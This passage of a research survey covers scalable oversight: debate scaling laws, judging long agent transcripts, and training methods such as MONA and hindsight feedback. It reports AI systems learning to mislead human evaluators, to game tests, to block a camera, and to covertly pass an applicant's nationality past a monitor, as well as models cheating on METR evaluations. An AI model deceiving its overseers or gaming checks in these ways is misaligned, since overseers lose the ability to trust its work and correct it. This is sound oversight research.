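Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested many combinations of judges and debaters to estimate how the judge's success depends on the gap in skill between them. They gave each model one rating as a judge and another as a debater, using the Elo system from chess. If the judge's rating is J and the debater's is D, the predicted chance that the judge succeeds is 1/(1 + 10^((D − J)/400)).

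They then compared these ratings with each model's general Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher Elo ratings were better judges, but debaters with higher Elo ratings were no harder to judge. Results were similar on QuALITY and a logic dataset. On a fourth dataset, general ability made little difference in either role.

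This is encouraging for debate because it suggests that a better judge helps even when the debaters are very capable. The estimates are much less encouraging when there is a large gap between the overseer and the model being overseen. Engels and colleagues considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If the final model is 400 general Elo points above the original overseer, the estimated chance of success with debate is 51.7%, even with the best number of stages. At that gap, users would prefer the weaker model's answer about one time in 11.

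A judge who picked sides at random would succeed 50% of the time, and the estimated success rate approaches that level as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues calculated the 51.7% from fitted lines, because they ran only single stages, not the whole chain. The calculation also assumes that the stages are independent. If every model in the chain shares a misconception, adding stages won't remove it.

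### Longer transcripts

Model judges can also fail because there is too much to read. Researchers have begun to measure this with transcripts of AI agents using tools. They measure transcript length in tokens, turns or steps, which are poor guides to task length.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, gave judges two transcripts of the same task and asked which was better. The worse one was often only slightly worse, and the researchers balanced the pairs so that judges couldn't score well just by picking the longer or tidier transcript. Accuracy fell sharply on long transcripts for all three kinds of judge tested, including general language models and specialised reward models, though the median transcript had only nine turns.

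Length may not be the only cause of this drop. Short transcripts came disproportionately from tasks where the agent had to recognise that its tools were irrelevant or unavailable, while long ones came more often from tasks involving complex planning or recovery from errors. Two human annotators also agreed least about which transcript was better on planning tasks. AI judges produced the original labels, so some of the apparent errors on long transcripts could be errors in those labels.

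Long transcripts seem to make it especially hard to find where the work first went wrong. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compared judges' results on the longest quarter of transcripts with their overall results, and found that their accuracy in finding the first error fell more than their accuracy in judging individual steps. This is unsurprising, because a judge looking for the first error also has to judge every earlier step correctly, and a longer transcript gives it more chances to make a mistake. The decline isn't inevitable, since one version of Gemini that reasoned at length before answering stayed relatively stable on long transcripts.

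The effect of length is less clear for finished documents. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) measured accuracy by length on six datasets and found that judges were not consistently less accurate on longer documents. On one dataset, four judges did better on documents of below-average length than on the shortest or longest ones. On another, some judges did better as documents got longer. Length may matter less in a report because the report can repeat its main point many times, whereas the decisive mistake in an agent's transcript may appear only once.

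Showing the judge less text isn't a safe solution. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, used a script to produce correct runs of a simulated support desk, then inserted single faults into them. Some of these faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of such runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the correct versions just as often, because the text it saw was identical and contained no evidence of the fault. When Mohammadi also showed the same model the steps and told it to check each one, it caught every one of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs.

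### Twelve minutes of work, 121 steps

*AgentHorizon* (2026), by Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, shows especially clearly that a transcript can be long for a model to read even when the task is short. They recorded people doing tasks on a computer, such as designing a logo in two graphics programs. The typical item has 121 steps, each with a screenshot, and 83 items have at least 200. But the 850 recordings total 166 hours, an average of about 12 minutes each.

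The researchers created examples of failure by pairing each recording with the instruction for a closely related task. In one example, the instruction is to draw a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon and then correctly completes the remaining steps, recolouring and exporting the shape.

On the harder part of the benchmark, the best judge was GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the recording and opening selected screenshots. It accepted 71.8% of the successful recordings and rejected 90.0% of the mismatched ones, for an average of 80.9%. When it received the whole recording at once, its average was 68.6%. But looking up steps helps only if the judge can identify which steps to look up, and tools lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's average from 77.6% to 70.4%.

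The 80.9% comes from the harder part, so it is not an estimate for all recordings of this length. Lù and colleagues assigned items to that part based on how often three other models misjudged them, and GPT-5.5 averaged 92.6% on the easier part. The failures were recordings of people competently carrying out the wrong request, and nobody was trying to hide the failures from the judge.

Human review was slow even for these short tasks. Checking the 850 mismatched pairs took 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each, slightly longer than the recordings. The researchers also did not use 327 of the 850 recordings as examples of success because they couldn't resolve reviewers' concerns about them. If 12-minute tasks can leave this much doubt, reference verdicts for week-long tasks will take a lot of reviewers' time.

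### Ability, information and length

The judges in these experiments have different disadvantages, and a method that helps with one may not help with another. The judge lacked information in the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, in those where Kenton and colleagues hid the article, and in Mohammadi's when it saw only the final reply. Debate or a fuller record can help in such cases by supplying the missing facts.

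The code and logic experiments involve a gap in ability, as do Kenton and colleagues' questions without an article and Engels and colleagues' TruthfulQA results. In these experiments, the judge can see everything but may not understand it, so debate helps only if the critic makes the problem easier and the judge solves what remains.

In the results by transcript length, the judge has the whole record but may overlook the part that matters. A critic could help a great deal by pointing to that part, such as step 12 of 200, but the debate experiments used short problems and the transcript experiments had no debate. None of these results gives a judge's accuracy at different task lengths, so they can't establish the range of task lengths over which judges stay accurate. Transcript length is not a substitute for task length, because a judge might assess a 200-step recording of a 12-minute task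 well and still misjudge a two-page plan that took an expert a week.

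## Training experiments with short-range and long-range feedback

In most of the experiments with human and AI judges, the judgments had no effect on the work being judged. During training, the model can learn to make more of the mistakes that judges overlook, so a judge who was accurate before training may be much less accurate afterwards.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with two small language models of about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions from the QuALITY reading test and argued for its answers. The other wrote programs for difficult coding problems. People then judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes per program, which they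 could run on their own test cases.

Wen and colleagues chose rewards that resembled ordinary human approval. They rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because people in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. For the reading questions, they used one reward model that imitated the verdicts of people who had judged similar answers without a time limit, and another that imitated users' votes on Chatbot Arena.

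| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

People approved more of the work after training, but the share of correct work barely rose. In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

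The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so reduced effort doesn't explain the result. Error rates also rose for most evaluators (71% to 90%, depending on the reward), not just for a few gullible ones.

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves. Afterwards they were more consistent, and people found the invented evidence in them more convincing. The coding model's wrong programs had usually failed the first test an evaluator tried, but after training some passed all three to five tests the evaluator tried. The programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluators wrote but 26.8% of the problem's full set, compared with 58.3%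 for the program written before training.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the inaccurate reward caused most of the problem. Feedback accuracy measured on a model's work before training can also overstate accuracy after training. For programs, evaluators' accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.3% after training with the inaccurate reward, although the kind of task and the time limit stayed the same. The experiment didn't vary task length or give evaluators AI help, so it doesn't show how much an AI critic would have slowed the decline.

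### Correcting the judge during training

One possible remedy is to keep updating the judge as the model changes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on work that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an AI alignment project. A stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert with little time, and a weaker judge gave most of the rewards.

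When nobody corrected the weak judge, the expert's scores for the work rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Even at the best stopping point the researchers found, the model had improved only 8% as much on stories and 39% as much on plans as it did when the expert graded everything.

Ye and Benton then had the expert write feedback on new work at regular intervals, and trained the weak judge on that feedback. For plans, this produced the full improvement with a tenth as many expert judgements as having the expert grade everything. For stories, it produced about 80% of the improvement with a twentieth as many. The expert's written reasons were important, because a judge trained only on the expert's numerical scores became unreliable within 200 training steps of each update.

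A twentieth is still about 7,500 expert judgements, which would cost $15 million instead of $2 million at the earlier budget's $2,000 per judgement. The comparison is rough, because that budget assumed a model already trained on shorter tasks. Ye and Benton's results also come from work that takes minutes to read, and they ran each method only once or twice. Their expert was a model, so any mistakes it made counted as correct answers.

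### Short optimization with long-range approval

Both studies rewarded the model for one piece of work at a time. An agent on a long task takes many actions, and an early action can make a later one look better than it is. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method for this problem, developed at Google DeepMind.

The experiments divide an agent's work into steps, and each step receives one piece of feedback. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesirable action earns a high reward, as when a model invents a quotation to support its answer. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent follows an undesirable strategy in which at least two steps are each necessary for the high total reward. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have detected.

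Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages multi-step hacks because it gives an early action credit for the rewards that follow. Let s_i be the situation at step i, a_i the agent's action and r(s_i, a_i) the reward for that action. Training then favours actions that maximise the expected value of

r(s_i, a_i) + γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + …

and so on to the last step, T. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. The *optimization horizon* is the number of steps whose rewards affect what the agent learns to do now.

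MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It cuts the optimization horizon to one step, so training maximises only

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. r_A is *approval feedback*, because the overseer judges whether the action looks useful without seeing its results. *Outcome feedback* depends on what happened afterwards. An agent trained with MONA can still carry out a long plan, but it learns the plan because an overseer found each step sensible in advance.

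Giving feedback on every step isn't enough to prevent hacks that span several steps. If training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps, the agent can learn steps that look good individually but also prepare a hack. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues therefore gave ordinary training and MONA the same rewards at each step, and changed only whether later rewards affected earlier actions.

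### Easy tests, biased loans and a blocked camera

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed.

After about 500 training steps, the agent trained in the ordinary way was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The tests were correct and the program passed them all, but neither was useful. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward during training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

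The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent first had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any discussion of nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

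With ordinary training, the agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed the nationality in otherwise identical applications, the agent's score fell sharply, so its summaries had evidently been covertly conveying the applicant's nationality. The same change hardly affected the agent trained with MONA, whose score was about the best possible without using nationality.

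The reward for the final decision seems to have influenced the agent's behavior much more than the monitor did. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so the agent was rewarded for discussing nationality, yet it still passed the information covertly. They suggest that it did so because the original model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which shaped what it tried during training.

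Another check tested whether the loan hack needed both steps. A fixed copy of the original model made decisions from the agent's summaries. Early in ordinary training, this copy did nearly as well as the agent, so a slanted summary was enough. Later the agent did better than the copy, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate how it wrote and read the summaries.

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The designers wanted one box in the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected it going in. An agent could earn more by blocking the camera with a box before pushing both into the hole. Ordinary training produced this hack, while MONA produced the intended behaviour. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had already learned it.

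Hacks were easy to find in all three environments, and the first two had only two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two agents could have earned more by secretly taking turns to win at low prices. The agents tried this during ordinary training but didn't settle on it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA would prevent it.

### How far ahead to optimize

Training doesn't have to choose between one step and the whole task. In the M-step version of MONA, it maximises

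E[Σ γ^(j−i) r_I(s_j, a_j)] + r_A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1}),

where the sum runs from j = i to j = i + M. The symbol E means an average over the ways the task could unfold, given how the agent behaves and how its surroundings respond. The index j counts steps from the current one, i. M sets how far ahead immediate rewards count, γ discounts them as before, and r_A is the overseer's approval at the first step beyond that range. The published sum contains M + 1 rewards, although the experiments use M = 1 to mean a single step.

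Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon in the camera game from one step to the full 50. They took accurate approval from a policy that solved the game as intended, and added random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. With accurate approval, the agent did well at a horizon of one step. Hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without hacking at some horizons.

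The safe horizon also depended on how long the hack took. In another version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead training could optimize before the hack appeared. A developer who doesn't know what hacks are possible can't calculate this limit and has to guess cautiously.

A longer horizon doesn't always make an agent more dangerous or more effective. Farquhar and colleagues give a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and earns 91 points, while an agent that looks two steps ahead takes the other path and earns −91. An agent with a short horizon could also stumble into the first part of a long hack because that part earns immediate reward. There is therefore no general proof that short horizons rule out long hacks, though they consider stumbling into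 one much less dangerous than optimizing for it.

The MONA paper recommends making a step no larger than the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, so amplified oversight could allow longer steps. Suppose overseers can judge two hours of an agent's work without help and eight hours with an AI critic. The critic would then allow steps four times as long, and the agent could learn more from what works within each step. This is an inference, because the experiments didn't combine MONA with amplified oversight or test whether such oversight permits longer steps.

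In the camera experiment, the agent with accurate approval performed well at a horizon of one step. This suggests that improving the overseer might also let developers keep the steps short without losing much performance.

Accurate verdicts on complete tasks of up to eight hours don't by themselves justify eight-hour steps in a longer project. To approve eight hours of work in the middle of a three-month project, an overseer must also predict how useful that work will be in the remaining weeks. For safety, Farquhar and colleagues also say that each step should be too short for the agent to do unacceptable damage.

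Steps can also be too small to judge sensibly. In an online discussion about agents that operate a computer, one of MONA's developers suggested grouping perhaps a hundred clicks or similar actions into one step. He also recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each step, which would prevent many simple mistakes while keeping later consequences out of the reward.

### Judging before or after the outcome

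People usually judge advice better once they know how it turned out, so keeping consequences out of the reward seems odd. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes training on feedback given in hindsight. The researchers trained chatbots to advise customers who couldn't see all the details of the products on sale. With ordinary feedback, a customer rated the chatbot straight after the conversation. Training on these ratings produced a chatbot that might claim a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

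In Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the customer makes a decision and another model simulates the result before anyone gives a rating. The customer might learn that the television lacks the required resolution. Liang and colleagues used a larger language model as both the simulated customer and the simulator. They argue that even an imperfect simulator helps, as long as the chatbot's words don't affect the simulated result, because raising the customer's hopes then no longer raises the rating.

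A study of 200 people compared the resulting chatbots. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the two almost equally, at 3.74 out of 5 for ordinary training and 3.69 for hindsight training. Once they learned whether their purchases met their requirements, the average rating fell to 2.65 for ordinary training and barely changed for hindsight training, at 3.71. With ordinary training, 64% of people regretted their decision, compared with 23% with hindsight training. On a scale where an unsuitable purchase scores −1, buying nothing scores 0 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1, the average was −0.16 for ordinary training and 0.43 for hindsight training.

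Farquhar and colleagues reply that this addresses single-step hacking but can bring back multi-step hacking. They tested this risk with the loan applications. A fixed model read the agent's summary and made the loan decision, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. Although training still optimized only one step ahead, the agent learned to slant its summaries so that the fixed model used nationality without any explicit mention of it.

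The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in two ways. In the shopping study, the outcome matched what the customer wanted, since a television either had the required resolution or didn't. In the loan experiment, the outcome measure was wrong because it rewarded decisions based on nationality. The fixed model also read the agent's words, whereas Liang and colleagues kept the conversation from their simulator. Hindsight should help when the outcome is a good measure of success and the agent can't influence the measurement.

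Those conditions are harder to meet on long tasks. An agent working for a month may write the progress reports and configure the tests that later serve as evidence of its success. When an outcome arrives too late to provide feedback, such as a court's ruling on a contract, a simulation can replace it, but the feedback is only as good as the simulator's predictions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages may need more elaborate simulations than theirs.

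Several options lie between a pure prediction and a real outcome. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to decide how much approval a step deserves, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main limitation or danger |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task personally | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
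| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Depends on the overseer understanding the plan |
| Delegates the prediction to a research team or prediction market | The predictors may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Rewards most of the hacks that ordinary training would |
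| Lets the agent finish the real task and uses the result | Is the same as ordinary training |

They expect that in many cases the overseer should predict how useful a step will be if the agent continues, and their main experiments used this approach. Debate or critique could help the overseer make this prediction, but the warning about prediction markets also applies to AI assistants. If the overseer asks whether a loan summary will lead to a high score, an assistant that notices the hidden information should answer yes. The overseer would instead have to ask whether the summary does what the bank intended.

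### Objections to a short horizon

The most obvious drawback of MONA is that overseers may reject good ideas they don't understand. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. An overseer predicting the move's value would have given it a low score.

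They reply that Go has a perfect measure of success, so if an agent makes a baffling move and wins, the move was good. But when an agent's baffling business plan earns a high reward, the plan may be brilliant or the measure of success may be wrong, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. It could then be reasonable to give up some brilliant plans to avoid harmful ones.

The loss need not reduce the agent to human ability. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert would expect to earn after the step, ideal MONA training does at least as well as copying the expert, because the agent chooses the best next step instead of repeating the expert's choice. An agent could also explain an unfamiliar idea to the overseer before acting, although this gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer when it is wrong.

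In the programming experiment, MONA's programs did better on the separate tests, which were the measure that mattered. But those tests existed only because the problems were simple. Without an independent measure, developers would see that MONA earns less reward but wouldn't know whether the agent had given up hacks or good work. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the models of early 2025 because developers could still detect and correct most hacks.

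Richard Ngo raised a different doubt in *Arguments against myopic training* (2020): a model trained to maximise immediate approval may still learn to pursue long-term goals of its own. Language models are trained to predict only the next word, yet they write coherent paragraphs. MONA removes one reason for an agent to learn a multi-step hack, but not the ability to plan one. If developers give a model a stable character with goals, that character might plan a hack that its training never rewarded.

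Farquhar and colleagues concede this point. They prove that the MONA objective, unlike ordinary training, gives an agent choosing an action no incentive to influence later situations or rewards. Their theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so it can't guarantee what goals a particular trained model will have.

Under the theorem, the agent also still has a reason to influence the overseer's approval of the current step. This limits MONA most clearly where judges are easy to fool. Wen and colleagues' models misled people with a single answer or program. If an overseer accepts 65% of a model's wrong answers, splitting a long task into steps of that difficulty gives the model many chances to mislead the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues make what they call a pragmatic argument that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and prevent than multi-step ones. They expect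 developers to combine MONA with amplified oversight.

In the online discussion, a critic similarly objected that an agent might learn actions that please the judge but don't get anything done. The developer replied that many mistakes would correct themselves. For example, an overseer might carelessly approve opening a restaurant's menu when the agent should have clicked the booking link, but at the next step the overseer would see the menu and approve going back. This works when a mistake soon becomes visible, but it wouldn't help with a slightly misleading entry in a project's records that nobody looks at for three weeks.

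### When another model supplies the approval

The camera game used approval calculated from an ideal solution, which a developer wouldn't have on a real task. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) instead used approval from simple models trained on examples of good and bad behaviour. Heath's study is a small, single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, whereas Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning.

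Heath first checked the original result using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. This check confirms what the released data contain, but it doesn't independently repeat the full training runs.

With approval from the best trained model, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. An agent that usually fails has little opportunity to hack, so the result is weak evidence about safety. Heath's runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random starting point. Longer training might produce a useful agent or bring the hacking back.

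### Errors over a long deployment

Even successful training leaves some errors, and a deployed agent has many opportunities to make them. Buhl's safety case sketch for an AI research agent trained by debate therefore requires training to continue after deployment and limits the agent to work where users can tolerate some errors.

Small error rates add up over many actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously wrong. The chance of avoiding a serious error is about 90% over a day, 50% over a week, and 5% over 30 days. Over a year, the agent would make about 37 such errors on average. This may be acceptable if users can find and undo each one, but an agent that is right 99.99% of the time is far too unreliable if a single error could cause irreversible harm.

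The agent needs continued training because it will get tasks unlike any it saw before deployment, and its earlier error rate may not hold on them. New feedback can correct the agent only as fast as the overseer discovers its mistakes. If a type of error takes six months to discover, the agent in this example would make about 18 such errors before anyone could train it to stop. The delay does more harm in research, where later experiments may build on a false result.

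The errors may not be independent either. Eighteen unrelated mistakes in a research programme might do little damage, while 18 that support the same false conclusion could mislead everyone who relies on the research. The average error rate would be the same in both cases. It could also be low for an agent that behaves well on ordinary work but badly on the few actions where the stakes are highest.

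Buhl concludes that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment more broadly, because their developers tend to justify a finished system when they deploy it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Following the engineers' approach for an agent on long tasks would mean deciding before training which actions are too dangerous to depend on an overseer's approval.

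## Observations of long AI work being checked

Research groups and companies have recorded what happened when people or programs checked AI work outside the usual oversight experiments. The work includes programming tasks of many hours, research projects lasting six days, and more than two years of code changes at one company. These tasks resemble the work amplified oversight is meant for more closely than questions about a 20-minute story do. But good reference verdicts are scarce, most of these studies have no comparison group, and the cases were hand-picked. Some figures come from companies describing their own work.

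### One set of runs, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

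| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The model behaves the same way in all three rows, and only the verdict differs. A program can confirm that an output is correct, but someone still has to decide whether the model's method was legitimate, so the dispute is about judgement as well as capability.

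Each rule also has its own bias. Counting a cheating run as a failure can underrate the model, which might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding a bug in the test as skill at the task. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval spans less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. Because the suite has few very long tasks, a few verdicts can change the estimate a lot.

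METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from the general trend, and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. It also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so new wording could change the same model's measured horizon.

The 11.3-hour figure also depends on the evaluators having found all the cheating, because any they missed counted as success. If a developer had used the same tests as a training reward without this review, runs in which the model cheated successfully would have earned full reward.

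### Code that passes its tests

Even when a model doesn't cheat, its code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people responsible for the project. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Each task had taken the projects' developers between 20 minutes and four hours, and the average was 1.3 hours. The model's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found that none could be merged into the project without substantial extra work.

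Four of those 15 attempts had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't correctly do what the task required. The staff estimated that fixing each one would take an average of 26 minutes, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task.

Four attempts are too few to estimate how often code that passes tests is unacceptable. If a third of passing code were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain no acceptable attempt about 20% of the time. The staff who read the code were also not the projects' maintainers, who decide what to merge.

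In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written changes. Five models had written them for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems, and most had passed its tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their reviews.

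For this adjustment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. The researchers therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On this scale, models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests.

The 68% figure also shows how uncertain a reference verdict can be. All 47 changes had passed review once, yet a new review contradicted the original verdict on about a third of them. If the original decisions were the reference, a skilled maintainer would have a feedback accuracy of 68% on these accepted changes. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the maintainers saw old code and couldn't run the usual automatic checks. Much of it concerned finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of the human-written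 changes as at least 80% of the way to acceptable.

The tests missed several kinds of fault. Some changes ignored the project's standards or were needlessly long, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the reported problem. The tests wrongly rejected far fewer changes than they wrongly passed. Maintainers reviewed a small set of rejected changes, covering 27 issues, and found a valid solution for only one. Failing the tests was therefore much stronger evidence of bad work than passing them was of good work. Similarly, a lawyer whose AI assistant finds no flaw in a contract has only weak evidence that the contract is sound.

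The estimated time horizon also depends on whether tests or maintainers judge the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both figures are rough, because SWE-bench has a narrow range of task lengths. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. The comparison therefore measures how much the tests overrate a first attempt, and the models might do much better with feedback.

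It isn't clear whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments grows with task length. The human solutions in the March study changed about 17 lines on average. Those in the 2025 study changed more than 500, and reviewers there found none of the attempts acceptable. This would be consistent with a gap that grows with the size of the work, but the models, projects and reviewers also differed. Chen and colleagues conclude from their survey of research on long agent tasks that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer, but they did not measure how quickly this happens.

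### Research projects graded by the original authors

Longer, less clearly defined work needs a different kind of reference verdict. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and a separate budget for running experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

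The agents searched the literature, repaired their computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. It tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and argued that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

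These verdicts are unusually well informed, but they took experts days to produce, so the study covers only two projects. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They also had no paper to grade that human researchers had written in six days on the same budget, so the study can't compare agents with people. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. They released the reviews so that others could check their conclusions.

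The agents could also get reviews from a separate model instance that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance, and its usual verdict was "Weak Reject". It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, for example that one agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied.

The automated reviewer therefore agreed with the authors that both papers should be rejected, though it was milder. This is very weak evidence that it is accurate, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would have agreed just as often. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell such a reviewer from an accurate one. Testing the reviewer properly would require some papers good enough to accept.

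The agents also had trouble using the criticism. The automated reviews listed the most serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. When reviews objected to the basic design, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, although they needed to start again. One of the outside review tools was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

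The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, in case their setup had held the first agents back. This agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one. Most of the same failures appeared, and the automated reviewer again rejected the drafts.

### Finding faults and reaching the right verdict

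A reviewer can make many correct criticisms and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose 16 of a reviewer's 20 criticisms of a contract are correct, but it misses a definition on page 40 that makes the warranty worthless. The client may fix the 16 faults and sign a bad contract. Studies of automated review mostly count or rate criticisms, so they do not show how accurate the final decision is.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compares AI and human reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals, with the help of 45 expert scientists. Of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8% were correct. Three AI reviewers together criticised 83.0% of the parts of a paper that a human panel did, but made only 46.3% of the panel's specific criticisms, so an AI reviewer could criticise the right part of a paper and still miss the problem the panel saw there.

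Two AI reviewers also made the same criticism of the same part more often than two human reviewers did (20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4%). An additional AI review therefore adds fewer new criticisms than its length suggests, and agreement between several AI reviewers is weaker evidence than agreement between people.

AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, tried AI-written reviews alongside human ones. In the survey described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, while 49.4% said the AI review had overlooked points that a human reviewer would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Because the survey collected opinions, it can't show whether the changed evaluations were better.

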